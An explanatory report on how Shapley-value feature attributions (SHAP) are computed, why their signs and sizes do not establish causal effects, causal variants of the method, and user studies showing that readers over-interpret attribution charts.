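# How people read feature attributions as causal stories, and whether more features make it worse

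## What does a feature attribution say?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns a signed number to each of the model's inputs, and together the numbers account for the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. The most common methods and software for this are called SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Institutions in lending, healthcare and public services use such explanations to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show that they comply with regulation (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*).

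Readers often conclude from a feature attribution that changing an input would change the outcome, or that the input causes the outcome. These conclusions may be true, but the attribution does not establish them. Longer lists of inputs may make the problem worse, though the mathematical case for this is much stronger than the experimental one. Both issues depend on how the attributions are calculated.

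### Models, features and predictions

In this report, a model is a function that takes in values and returns a number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, savings and years in their current job, and return the probability that they will repay a loan. Each input is called a feature, and the output is called the prediction. Some models are short formulas that anyone can read, but others combine hundreds of decision trees, or millions of weights in a neural network, and nobody can follow them just by reading them.

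*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single prediction, such as a patient's diagnosis, from global explanations, which concern a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. SHAP values for a single case are local. Suppose the bank's model gives past applicants 0.70 on average and gives one new applicant 0.62. An attribution for her might list income at −0.10, savings at −0.03 and years in the job at +0.05. These are the features' contributions, and they add up to −0.08, the difference between her 0.62 and the average of 0.70. The contributions are measured from that average, which is called the baseline.

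### The Shapley value

There are endless ways to split −0.08 into three parts. The usual choice comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on this rule, and showed that several existing explanation methods share the same additive form.

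The calculation starts with no information about the applicant, so the best guess is the average prediction. It then adds her features one at a time, in some order, and records how much the expected output changes when income is added. That change can depend on which features were added before income, so the calculation is repeated for every possible order. The Shapley value of income for this applicant is the average of these changes.

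In symbols, let d be the number of features, and let v(S) be the expected output when the values of the features in the set S are the only information available. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set ∅. The right-hand bracket is the change that comes from adding feature i to S. The left-hand one is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give it a simple meaning: it is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

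φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Much of the appeal of Shapley's rule comes from a uniqueness proof. It is the only rule that distributes the whole payoff, gives equal credit to players who add the same amount to every group, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and is additive, so that a player's credit in the sum of two games equals the sum of the credits in each. Additivity is the least obvious requirement. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game-theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The proof shows that exactly one formula meets these requirements, but not whether that formula answers a question that a loan applicant has.

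One property does hold for every model and every case, provided the computation is exact. This is the sum rule:

prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d.

The Shapley values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is also called completeness or efficiency. Because of it, Kumar and colleagues suggest reading a set of Shapley values as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", that is, why the model made this prediction rather than the average one. They add that the average can be an odd comparison, since the model may not output it for any possible case.

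For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between this person's value and the average value. So even a feature with a very large coefficient has a contribution of zero for anyone who is average on it.

### Filling in the absent features

The formula uses v(S), the model's expected output when some features are missing. Most models cannot run on incomplete inputs, so the software fills the gaps with other people's data. To estimate v(S) when only the applicant's income is known, it keeps her income, takes savings and job tenure from someone in a background dataset, and runs the model. It repeats this with many people from the dataset and averages the outputs.

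SHAP's baseline and contributions both depend on the choice of background rows. With d features, an exact calculation goes through 2^(d−1) sets for each feature, or 524,288 when there are 20 features, so general-purpose software works with a sample. Hwang and colleagues reran the same procedure with 100 background rows, the number commonly used in SHAP's own tutorials, and found that the order of the features could change while the model and the prediction stayed the same. For one credit refusal that the model predicted with high confidence, two runs produced top-three lists with no feature in common.

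A deeper disagreement concerns which values may stand in for the missing ones. In the interventional version, the software draws them without regard to the features it has kept:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

In the conditional version, it draws only values that go with the features it has kept:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the applicant has a high income, the conditional version fills in savings typical of high earners, while the interventional version may fill in a student's savings. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent, but income and savings are not, and neither are most features in real data.

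*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how much the choice between the interventional and conditional versions can change an attribution. Two features each take the value 0 or 1, half the time each, and they always have the same value. The model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is ½. The interventional version gives the whole difference of ½ to feature 1. The conditional version gives ¼ to each, because knowing feature 2 helps one predict the output, even though the model doesn't use it.

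Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. Its drawback is that the software runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. If one feature is defined as the product of two others, replacing its value independently creates an impossible row, and the model's output on that row is little evidence of what it learned from data. Kumar and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates among real applicants but not on the artificial rows, so that its explanations look fair. The conditional version avoids impossible rows and can expose a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race. But it needs a second model of how the features depend on each other, and adding an exact copy of one feature can change the credit given to the others even though every prediction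 stays the same. Covert and colleagues still favour it, as the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

Practitioners have mostly settled on the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but approximated them by assuming independent features, and the interventional version is now common in the Python package, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). The name "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention changes the numbers fed to the model, not anything in the applicant's life.

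### Two models with the same chart

A small example that can be worked by hand shows the limits of the sum rule. Two features are each "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. They are independent, so the interventional and conditional versions are the same. Model A outputs 100 if both features are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Model B starts from −50 and adds 75 for each "yes". The case to be explained is one in which both features are "yes".

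Model A outputs 100 for this case. One combination in four gives 100 and the rest give 0, so the baseline is 25. (Model A never outputs 25, which is the oddity Kumar and colleagues have in mind.) Knowing only that feature 1 is "yes" raises the expected output to 50, because feature 2 will be "yes" half the time. Feature 1 therefore adds 25 if it comes first in the order, and 50 if it comes after feature 2, when it raises the expected output from 50 to 100. Its attribution is the average of the two, 37.5, and by symmetry feature 2 gets the same.

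Model B also outputs 100, since −50 + 75 + 75 = 100. Its four equally likely outputs are −50, 25, 25 and 100, so its baseline is 25 as well. Learning that feature 1 is "yes" raises the expected output from 25 to 62.5, and then learning feature 2 raises it to 100. Each feature adds 37.5, whichever is learned first.

The two explanations are identical, with a prediction of 100, a baseline of 25, and a contribution of 37.5 from each feature. But if one feature is switched to "no", model A's prediction drops to 0 and model B's drops to 25. A reader who has only the chart cannot tell which will happen.

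The 37.5 also doesn't match the drop in either model, which is 100 in A and 75 in B. In model B, this is because contributions are measured from the average, which is halfway between "no" and "yes". Model A also has an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Neither "yes" has an effect alone, and the Shapley value splits their joint effect equally.

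The explanations do come apart for other cases.

| Feature 1, feature 2 | Model A: output | Model A: contributions | Model B: output | Model B: contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 100 | +37.5, +37.5 | 100 | +37.5, +37.5 |
| yes, no | 0 | +12.5, −37.5 | 25 | +37.5, −37.5 |
| no, no | 0 | −12.5, −12.5 | −50 | −37.5, −37.5 |

In model B, a "yes" on feature 1 gets an attribution of 37.5 whatever the other feature is. In model A, it gets 37.5 when the other feature is "yes" and 12.5 when the other is "no". Someone who sees charts for many cases could notice this difference, but an applicant who sees only her own chart could not.

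Products of features behave like model A in general. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two such features have values of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each receives ½.

The split also depends on the reference case that the prediction is compared with. Sarpong and Commey take the product of two features, which is model A on a scale from 0 to 1, and explain the case where both are 1. If both features are 0 in the reference case, each gets ½. If feature 1 is already 1 and feature 2 is 0, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1. Both answers are correct because they compare the same prediction with different reference cases.

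### The sign of a contribution

The size of a contribution is a poor guide to the effect of changing the feature, and its sign does not give the direction of that effect. An example with one feature is enough to show why.

Let the feature take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often.

| Value of the feature | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average output | 1 | 1 |

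With a single feature, the contribution is the prediction minus the baseline. When the feature is 1, both models output 0 against an average of 1, so the contribution is −1 in both. If we want a higher output, raising the feature to 2 works in model C, where the output goes from 0 to 2, but not in model D, where the output stays at 0 and only lowering the feature to 0 increases it. The contribution of −1 shows that the output is below average at this value, but not how the output would change if the feature were higher or lower.

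A feature can have a positive contribution even when increasing it would lower the score. Kumar and colleagues use the curve f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. A person at x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the contribution is +2. She is at the top of the curve, so moving x in either direction lowers her score, though readers may naturally infer from her above-average x and positive contribution that a higher x would help. A contribution of zero can also mislead. If a model outputs the value of a feature that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the contribution at 1 is zero, even though every change to the feature changes the output.

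Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's contribution does not by itself show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score. If a lender's model subtracts points in proportion to debt, an applicant with less debt than average gets a positive contribution from debt, even though more debt would lower her score. Because the model is linear, a reader who also knows the average debt can work out the direction.

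*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result behind examples of this kind. It covers any method that obeys the sum rule and a linearity condition, which requires that in a model without interactions each feature receives what it would receive on its own. SHAP satisfies both. For any behaviour of the model near the case, rising or falling, and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with exactly that behaviour and attribution. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The construction works because the attribution depends on the average over the whole background. Changing the model far from the case shifts that average, and therefore the attribution, without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

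So no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than a coin flip at telling whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. This is a worst-case result for the whole class of models, and a particular bank's model need not be the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-feature curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope of the curve in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases. They then trained neural networks on standard datasets, moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range, and compared the results with predictions based on SHAP values. Those predictions were close to random guessing. The experiment suggests that the problem is not limited to contrived functions, though it tested only neural networks, and simpler models might do better.

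### Four readings that go beyond the numbers

A reader might draw two kinds of claim from a chart. A model-level claim is about how the model's output depends on its inputs, for example that the bank's model would return a higher probability if the number in the income field were larger. A world-level claim is about causes outside the model, for example that higher income makes people repay their loans. Janzing and colleagues formalize this distinction by treating a person's true properties and the values typed into the algorithm as different variables. They point out that the inputs cause the algorithm's output regardless of the causal relations among the true properties.

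Readers cannot tell from contributions alone what effect a change would have, what a person should change, how the model behaves in general, or what causes what in the world.

Reading a contribution as the effect of changing a feature is a claim about the model, and it is false for models A and B. The Shapley value is an average of what-if comparisons. When feature 1 comes last in model A, it adds 50, which is the mean of no change against background rows that also have a "yes" and a change of 100 against rows that have a "no". Readers can't recover that 100 from feature 1's contribution of 37.5.

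Advice on what to change requires even more information. In the bottom row of the first table, both features are "no". Changing only one of them gains 75 points in model B but nothing in model A until the other changes too, even though both contributions are negative in both models. Advice also depends on facts about the world that no chart contains, namely whether the person can make the change and what else about her it may alter. For example, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but resets her years in the job to zero.

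The model's general behaviour is also a model-level matter, but it concerns cases other than the one on the chart. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that age contributes −0.22 to the predicted heart-disease risk of a patient aged 43. She may assume that similar patients get similar values, but they do not if the model is unstable. In one of the paper's plots, patients of nearly the same age have contributions of opposite sign. Plotting many patients' age contributions against their ages helps prevent this mistake but can lead to another. In a second plot, the contribution of age rises from younger to older patients, yet when the researchers raised one patient's age and held everything else fixed, her predicted risk fell. The other features' contributions had changed along with her age, which a plot of one feature's contributions cannot show.

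Someone with access to the model can answer all these model-level questions directly by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries over inferring the answer from an attribution.

Querying a model cannot settle a claim about causes in the world. Suppose a model has learned that patients who take a certain heart drug are more likely to have heart disease. The drug gets a positive contribution, and rerunning the model without it lowers the predicted risk. Both results describe the model correctly, but the drug may still be protecting the patient. Such a test also holds every other input fixed, whereas *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) emphasises that in the real world, changing one feature may change another. The paper proposes a variant of the method that counts these knock-on effects, but it requires a diagram of which features influence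 which. The analyst has to draw that diagram from knowledge the trained model does not contain.

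## When does an attribution support a causal claim?

A causal reading of a feature attribution is sometimes correct. In the interventional version, which fills in missing features without regard to the ones it keeps, each contribution is an average of an input's real effects on the model's output. It is not the effect of any one change to that input, or an effect on anything outside the model.

### Setting an input is an intervention

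Causal inference distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. A bank that sees an applicant has a high income can expect her savings to be high too, but if a clerk types a high income into her form, the savings field doesn't change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference, in which E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y among cases where X₁ happens to equal x₁, and E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average of Y after someone sets X₁ to x₁.

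Janzing and colleagues apply the notation to v(S), the model's expected output when it has only the features in S. Normally each input copies a true property of the applicant. An analyst who sets some inputs by hand breaks that link for those inputs only, so the rest keep their usual joint distribution. This gives

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the interventional v(S). The argument needs no causal knowledge beyond the fact that a model's inputs cause its output.

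The Shapley formula averages differences of the form v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In the interventional version, each difference is the average effect of setting feature i to this applicant's value when the features in S already have her values. A contribution of −0.10 from income therefore means that replacing other people's incomes with hers causes the model's output to fall by 0.10, averaged over all orders and all background rows. Contributions in the conditional version don't have this causal meaning, because that version can assign a nonzero contribution to a feature that the model ignores.

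Janzing and colleagues also compared the interventional and conditional versions on linear models, where the coefficients give an exact answer. In one test, they drew four features at random from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The interventional values came closer to the exact answer. But that answer, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the test would not persuade someone who prefers the conditional version.

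### From an average effect to a single change

An applicant usually wants to know what one change would do, such as a slightly higher income with everything else the same. Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values serve such purposes. One version of Shapley values uses the model's output on impossible rows, and the other can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues argue that fixing these mathematical defects brings new complications, including a need for causal reasoning. Janzing and colleagues partly answer the objection about impossible rows, because the model's output on such a row is still a fact about the model. But their argument doesn't make the Shapley value, which is an average, any more useful to an applicant asking about one change.

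The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues makes the gap between the average and the single change precise. A user sees an attribution and must decide between two ways the model might behave near the case. For example, the output might rise or fall with income within a distance δ of the applicant's income. Besides the sum rule and the linearity condition, the theorem makes two assumptions:

- Incomes outside the band of width δ on either side are possible, and some of the background data lies there. If the background is the training data, one such applicant is enough.
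- The class of possible models contains every function that follows either behaviour inside the band and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

Call the user's sensitivity the lowest probability, over all falling models in the class, of correctly answering "falling". Specificity is the same for rising models and the answer "rising". Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

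A rule that correctly classifies every falling model at least 80% of the time will correctly classify some rising model at most 20% of the time. The same bound applies to rules for detecting whether a model responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero contributions as a sign that eligibility criteria had no effect.

The proof is for continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. That leaves out the yes/no features of models A and B, although those models show a similar ambiguity. The theorem also does not apply when the user knows enough about the model, for example that it is linear. A lender can build a model whose score never falls as income rises. The direction is then certain, but the user learns it from the model's design, not from the attribution.

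The theorem is compatible with the argument of Janzing and colleagues. A contribution can be a true average of causal effects without determining the individual effects, just as a class's average mark doesn't determine each pupil's mark. Running the model again can test for those effects, but it takes many runs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, with ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. It takes less computation to find the model's slope at the case. In their experiments, this sometimes did much better than SHAP on tabular data, but on images every method they tried performed close to random guessing.

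### A contribution without an effect

More runs of the model do not help with claims about the world, even if the model is perfect. Suppose an instrument is meant to measure an outcome Y but also picks up a disturbance C, so that its reading is X₁ = Y + C. A second instrument records the disturbance alone, so X₂ = C. The outcome and the disturbance are independent, and both average zero. The perfect predictor is

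f(X₁, X₂) = X₁ − X₂ = Y.

Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from X₁.

Suppose X₁ = 5 and X₂ = 2, so the outcome and the prediction are both 3. The model is linear, so the contributions are +5 and −2. The −2 is sound as a claim about the model, because changing the second input from 2 to 3 and leaving the first alone lowers the output from 3 to 2. But if the disturbance itself rises from 2 to 3, the first reading also rises, from 5 to 6. The prediction and the outcome both stay at 3, so the disturbance has no effect on Y even though its contribution is −2.

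The +5 is no better as a claim about the world. The instrument's reading depends on the outcome Y, so tampering with the instrument would change the prediction but not Y.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version of the problem. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simulation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

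where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Breakfast has no influence on who has diabetes. Yet for a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is above 95% if the carbohydrate intake was 20 and below 5% if it was 60, because a large breakfast already accounts for the high reading. Carbohydrates therefore get negative contributions when intake is high, and a careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

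Glucose is a collider here, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general but become related among patients with the same glucose reading. Martin and Haufe show that this can even reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In a second simulation, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and its contribution is positive when considered alone. Once glucose and average blood sugar are included, the overall contribution of a high body-mass index becomes negative.

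Their Shapley values are conditional and describe the best possible prediction of diabetes. The example with two instruments shows that interventional Shapley values have the same weakness.

### Adding causal knowledge

Several methods add information about causes to address this problem. The variant in *Causal Shapley Values* splits each feature's contribution into a direct part, from the model's use of that feature, and an indirect part, from the effect that setting the feature has on other features.

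The paper's example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and does not use the season. Ordinary interventional Shapley values are the same for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 degrees, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give some of the credit to the season, because it affects the temperature. The method needs a causal diagram of the features, but the paper also includes a procedure for cases where the analyst knows only part of the diagram.

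Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, not the outcome. In the two-instrument example, if the calculation sets the disturbance first, X₁ shifts with it and the expected prediction stays at 0. If it sets X₁ to 5 first, the expected prediction is 5, and setting the disturbance to 2 then lowers it to 3. The disturbance's attribution is the average of these two changes, 0 and −2, or −1. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in the glucose simulation, where causal Shapley values still gave negative credit to large breakfasts.

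Their own method, cc-Shapley, measures how informative a feature is about the actual outcome after someone has set the other features by hand. It replaces each difference in the Shapley formula with

E[Y | Xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The disturbance now gets an attribution of exactly zero. It carries no information about Y by itself, and X₁ no longer links it to Y once someone has set X₁ by hand.

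The table compares the methods on the same case. The conditional and cc-Shapley rows also assume that Y and C follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| Method | Contribution of X₁ (reading) | Contribution of X₂ (disturbance) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +5 | −2 | 3 |
| Conditional | +2.75 | +0.25 | 3 |
| Causal Shapley values | +4 | −1 | 3 |
| cc-Shapley | +2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |

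The number in the conditional row is small and positive because a reading of 5 comes with a disturbance of 2.5 on average, so a disturbance of only 2 suggests a slightly higher outcome.

In cc-Shapley, the contributions no longer add up to the prediction, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating a feature differently from its context. The values are also not causal effects, since the glucose reading gets +2.75 even though changing it would not affect Y. A related method, do-Shapley, counts only the effects of interventions on the outcome, and in the glucose example it gives zero to both glucose and breakfast. Those zeros are correct for a patient who wants to prevent diabetes, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement can be used to detect it.

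cc-Shapley requires a causal diagram that includes the outcome as well as the features, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences several of them at once. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid drawing a diagram by hand. One algorithm infers it from statistical tests of which variables are independent, and another estimates the strength of each causal link. The method then multiplies each feature's contribution by its share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so that the sum rule holds.

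In the paper's main simulation, smoking and stress raise both the risk of lung cancer and coffee consumption, while coffee has no effect on cancer. A standard SHAP method gave coffee an importance of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. But Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature without a causal path to the outcome, however heavily the model relies on it. If a cancer model did use coffee consumption, the attributions wouldn't show this to an auditor, and the rescaling would add coffee's share to other features. With the two instruments, Causal SHAP can't compute the shares, because neither reading affects the outcome and the rescaling would require dividing by zero.

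Results on real data do not establish whether the learned diagrams are right. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of their estimated importance and measured how well it predicted. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next-best method 0.8589, with a standard deviation above 0.02 for both. A feature can also raise the score by predicting well, whether or not it is a cause.

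### When the causal diagram is wrong

*Causal Shapley Values* gives an example of how much the causal diagram matters. A model outputs the value of feature 2 and ignores feature 1. The two features are correlated, and four diagrams fit the data: feature 1 may cause feature 2, feature 2 may cause feature 1, each may affect the other, or a hidden variable may cause both.

Suppose that both features average zero, that feature 2 is on average half of feature 1, and that in the case being explained feature 1 is 2 and feature 2 is 3. If feature 1 causes feature 2, their contributions are 0.5 and 2.5. If a hidden variable causes both, the contributions are 0 and 3. An analyst who chooses the wrong diagram therefore gives feature 1 an influence it does not have, or misses one it does have. Both pairs add up to 3, so the sum rule cannot reveal the mistake.

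A variant of the method considers only orders in which causes come before their effects. It correctly assigns zero to the disturbance in the two-instrument example, but adding a causal arrow that has no effect can change its attributions. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes", each feature gets ¼ when the output is 1 and there is no arrow between them. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from feature 1 to feature 2, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets ½.

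Errors in the causal diagram can also undo cc-Shapley's correction. Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley values equal ordinary conditional Shapley values when the features are causes of the outcome and nothing confounds them. So a doctor who wrongly draws glucose and breakfast as causes of diabetes would get the misleading breakfast contributions back. Causal SHAP learns the diagram from data, but it assumes that the dataset includes every common cause. If the lung cancer data did not record smoking, coffee and cancer would remain correlated even among people with equal stress, and the algorithm would keep a link between them. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the diagram to future work.

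### Interventions inside a language model

In most applications, nobody can intervene on the world to check an attribution, but researchers can intervene inside a neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to one recognisable kind of content. A small classifier, or probe, took these numbers as its features and predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to explain the probe's predictions.

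The researchers then changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of a feature's average contribution and the size of its effect was 0.26 for contributions from a linear probe and 0.28 for those from a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's coefficients did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

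Averaging partly explains the poor result on direction. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so in a linear probe a feature's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel over many sentences. The sign of what remains depends largely on chance differences between the 2,000 scored sentences and the 100 background sentences. Comparing the features active within a single sentence is fairer, but their contributions still correlated only weakly with the signed effects of switching them off, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network.

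These low correlations are consistent with Janzing and colleagues' argument, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. GPT-2 is outside the probe, so a feature can help the probe identify a positive sentence without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". If the researchers had changed the linear probe's inputs and recorded the probe's own output, the contributions would have matched the average effects exactly. For the network probe, SHAP and two other attribution methods had correlations with one another of 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than any of their correlations with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found causes.

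Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the features whose activity changed ranked higher by contribution. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance, although GPT-2's word preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task, and larger models may behave differently.

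## What do readers conclude that the numbers do not say?

Most people can read the ranking and signs in a feature attribution correctly. Many of them also draw conclusions that it does not support, often about how the prediction would change if a feature changed. Researchers have mostly measured these errors for claims about the model. For claims about causes outside the model, the direct evidence comes from a set of interviews in which nobody counted the errors.

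### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

A typical comprehension test asks about something the explanation shows. For example, a tester might ask the loan applicant whose income contributed −0.10 which feature lowered her prediction the most. If she answers "income", she can read the chart. But she may also believe that a higher income would have raised her prediction by 0.10, and the test would not detect that belief.

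Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, therefore added a second kind of question. They showed people an explanation and two statements, and asked whether each statement was true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The in-scope statement could be judged from the explanation, but the only correct answer for the out-of-scope statement was "cannot infer". Someone who judges the first correctly but calls the second true or false has understood the explanation and then drawn a conclusion it doesn't support.

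A conclusion is marked as over-reading if the chart does not support it, even if the conclusion is true. For example, someone who says that a higher body-mass index would raise a model's predicted diabetes risk may well be right about the model and still be over-reading the chart.

This makes the method strict, and it may overstate the problem in two ways. People who know that obesity raises the risk of diabetes may answer from that knowledge, even when the instructions tell them to go by the explanation. People also expect quiz questions to have answers, so some may avoid "cannot infer" whatever the chart looks like. Comparing several types of explanation helps with this second bias, because a general reluctance to choose "cannot infer" should lower the scores for every type.

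### What 200 people read into a bar chart

Xuan and colleagues tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about a model that used up to seven health measurements, such as glucose, insulin and body-mass index, to classify a person as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The others saw explanations of a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of thresholds.

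Each participant saw four explanations in random order:

- a bar chart of feature importance, showing how much the model relies on each feature overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes when two features vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the person's features that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation with a table of coefficients or as a tree diagram.

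Every explanation concerned a different disease and a different person, so that participants could not carry information from one to the next.

One in-scope statement about the bar chart was that the model uses all seven measurements and relies most on glucose. An out-of-scope statement was that raising a person's body-mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Readers cannot tell this from the bars, which show how much the model relies on each measurement but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk. For the logistic regression, the researchers had taken the absolute value of each coefficient, which removes the sign.

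The table shows the share of correct answers. Except for the 39% for counterfactuals, the out-of-scope figures are estimates calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | In-scope statement | Out-of-scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

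On the out-of-scope statement, readers of the bar chart were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three replies at random. So they leaned towards an answer that the chart did not contain, rather than just guessing. Across all eight statements, participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times on average, although it was correct for four.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Bar chart readers who judged the in-scope statement correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. But on the out-of-scope statement, readers who over-read the chart were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell. This reversal also appeared when participants saw the model itself, but the differences for the map and the counterfactual were not significant.

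Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, so the pattern probably doesn't come mainly from people who are unsure of everything.

Participants who were good at reading the explanations, as measured by the in-scope statements, did not score significantly better on the out-of-scope ones. Those with a background in science or technology scored better on the in-scope statements but not significantly better on the out-of-scope ones. Participants with more years of education scored somewhat better on both.

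Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also the most misleading. Their data only partly support this. On statements about what their explanation left out, readers of feature importance did significantly worse than readers of counterfactuals. But they did not do significantly worse than people who saw the model itself, even though they found their bar chart much easier to read than those people found the model. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been harder than others.

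This bar chart also differs from a SHAP chart. Its bars had no signs and described the model as a whole, while SHAP contributions are signed and describe one prediction. The models were also simple enough for anyone to inspect. Signs give readers more information, but readers may also take a minus sign next to a feature as an instruction to increase it. Researchers have to show people signed contributions to find out whether they do.

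### Nine readers of a SHAP chart

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for 70 to 90 minutes each. All nine had applied for a credit card before, and none had training in machine learning. They were told that a neural network with six features had given a score of 31 to a request for a higher credit limit from an applicant named Alex. They then saw three explanations of that score, one at a time.

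One explanation was a SHAP chart of how much each feature contributed to Alex's score. Another was a counterfactual, listing the smallest changes that would give him a better score. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation curves, each showing how his score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

The interviewer asked the same four questions about each explanation. Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? Did the current value of a given feature contribute positively or negatively? If that value increased and nothing else changed, would the score be higher or lower? What could Alex change to get a score of 50? The interviewer then asked how the participant had reached each answer.

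No single explanation contains enough information to answer all four questions. The table shows how many of the nine participants drew an answer from an explanation that could not support it.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest impact | answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Positive or negative | answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Effect of an increase | 4 | 1 | answerable |
| What to change | 3 | answerable | answerable |

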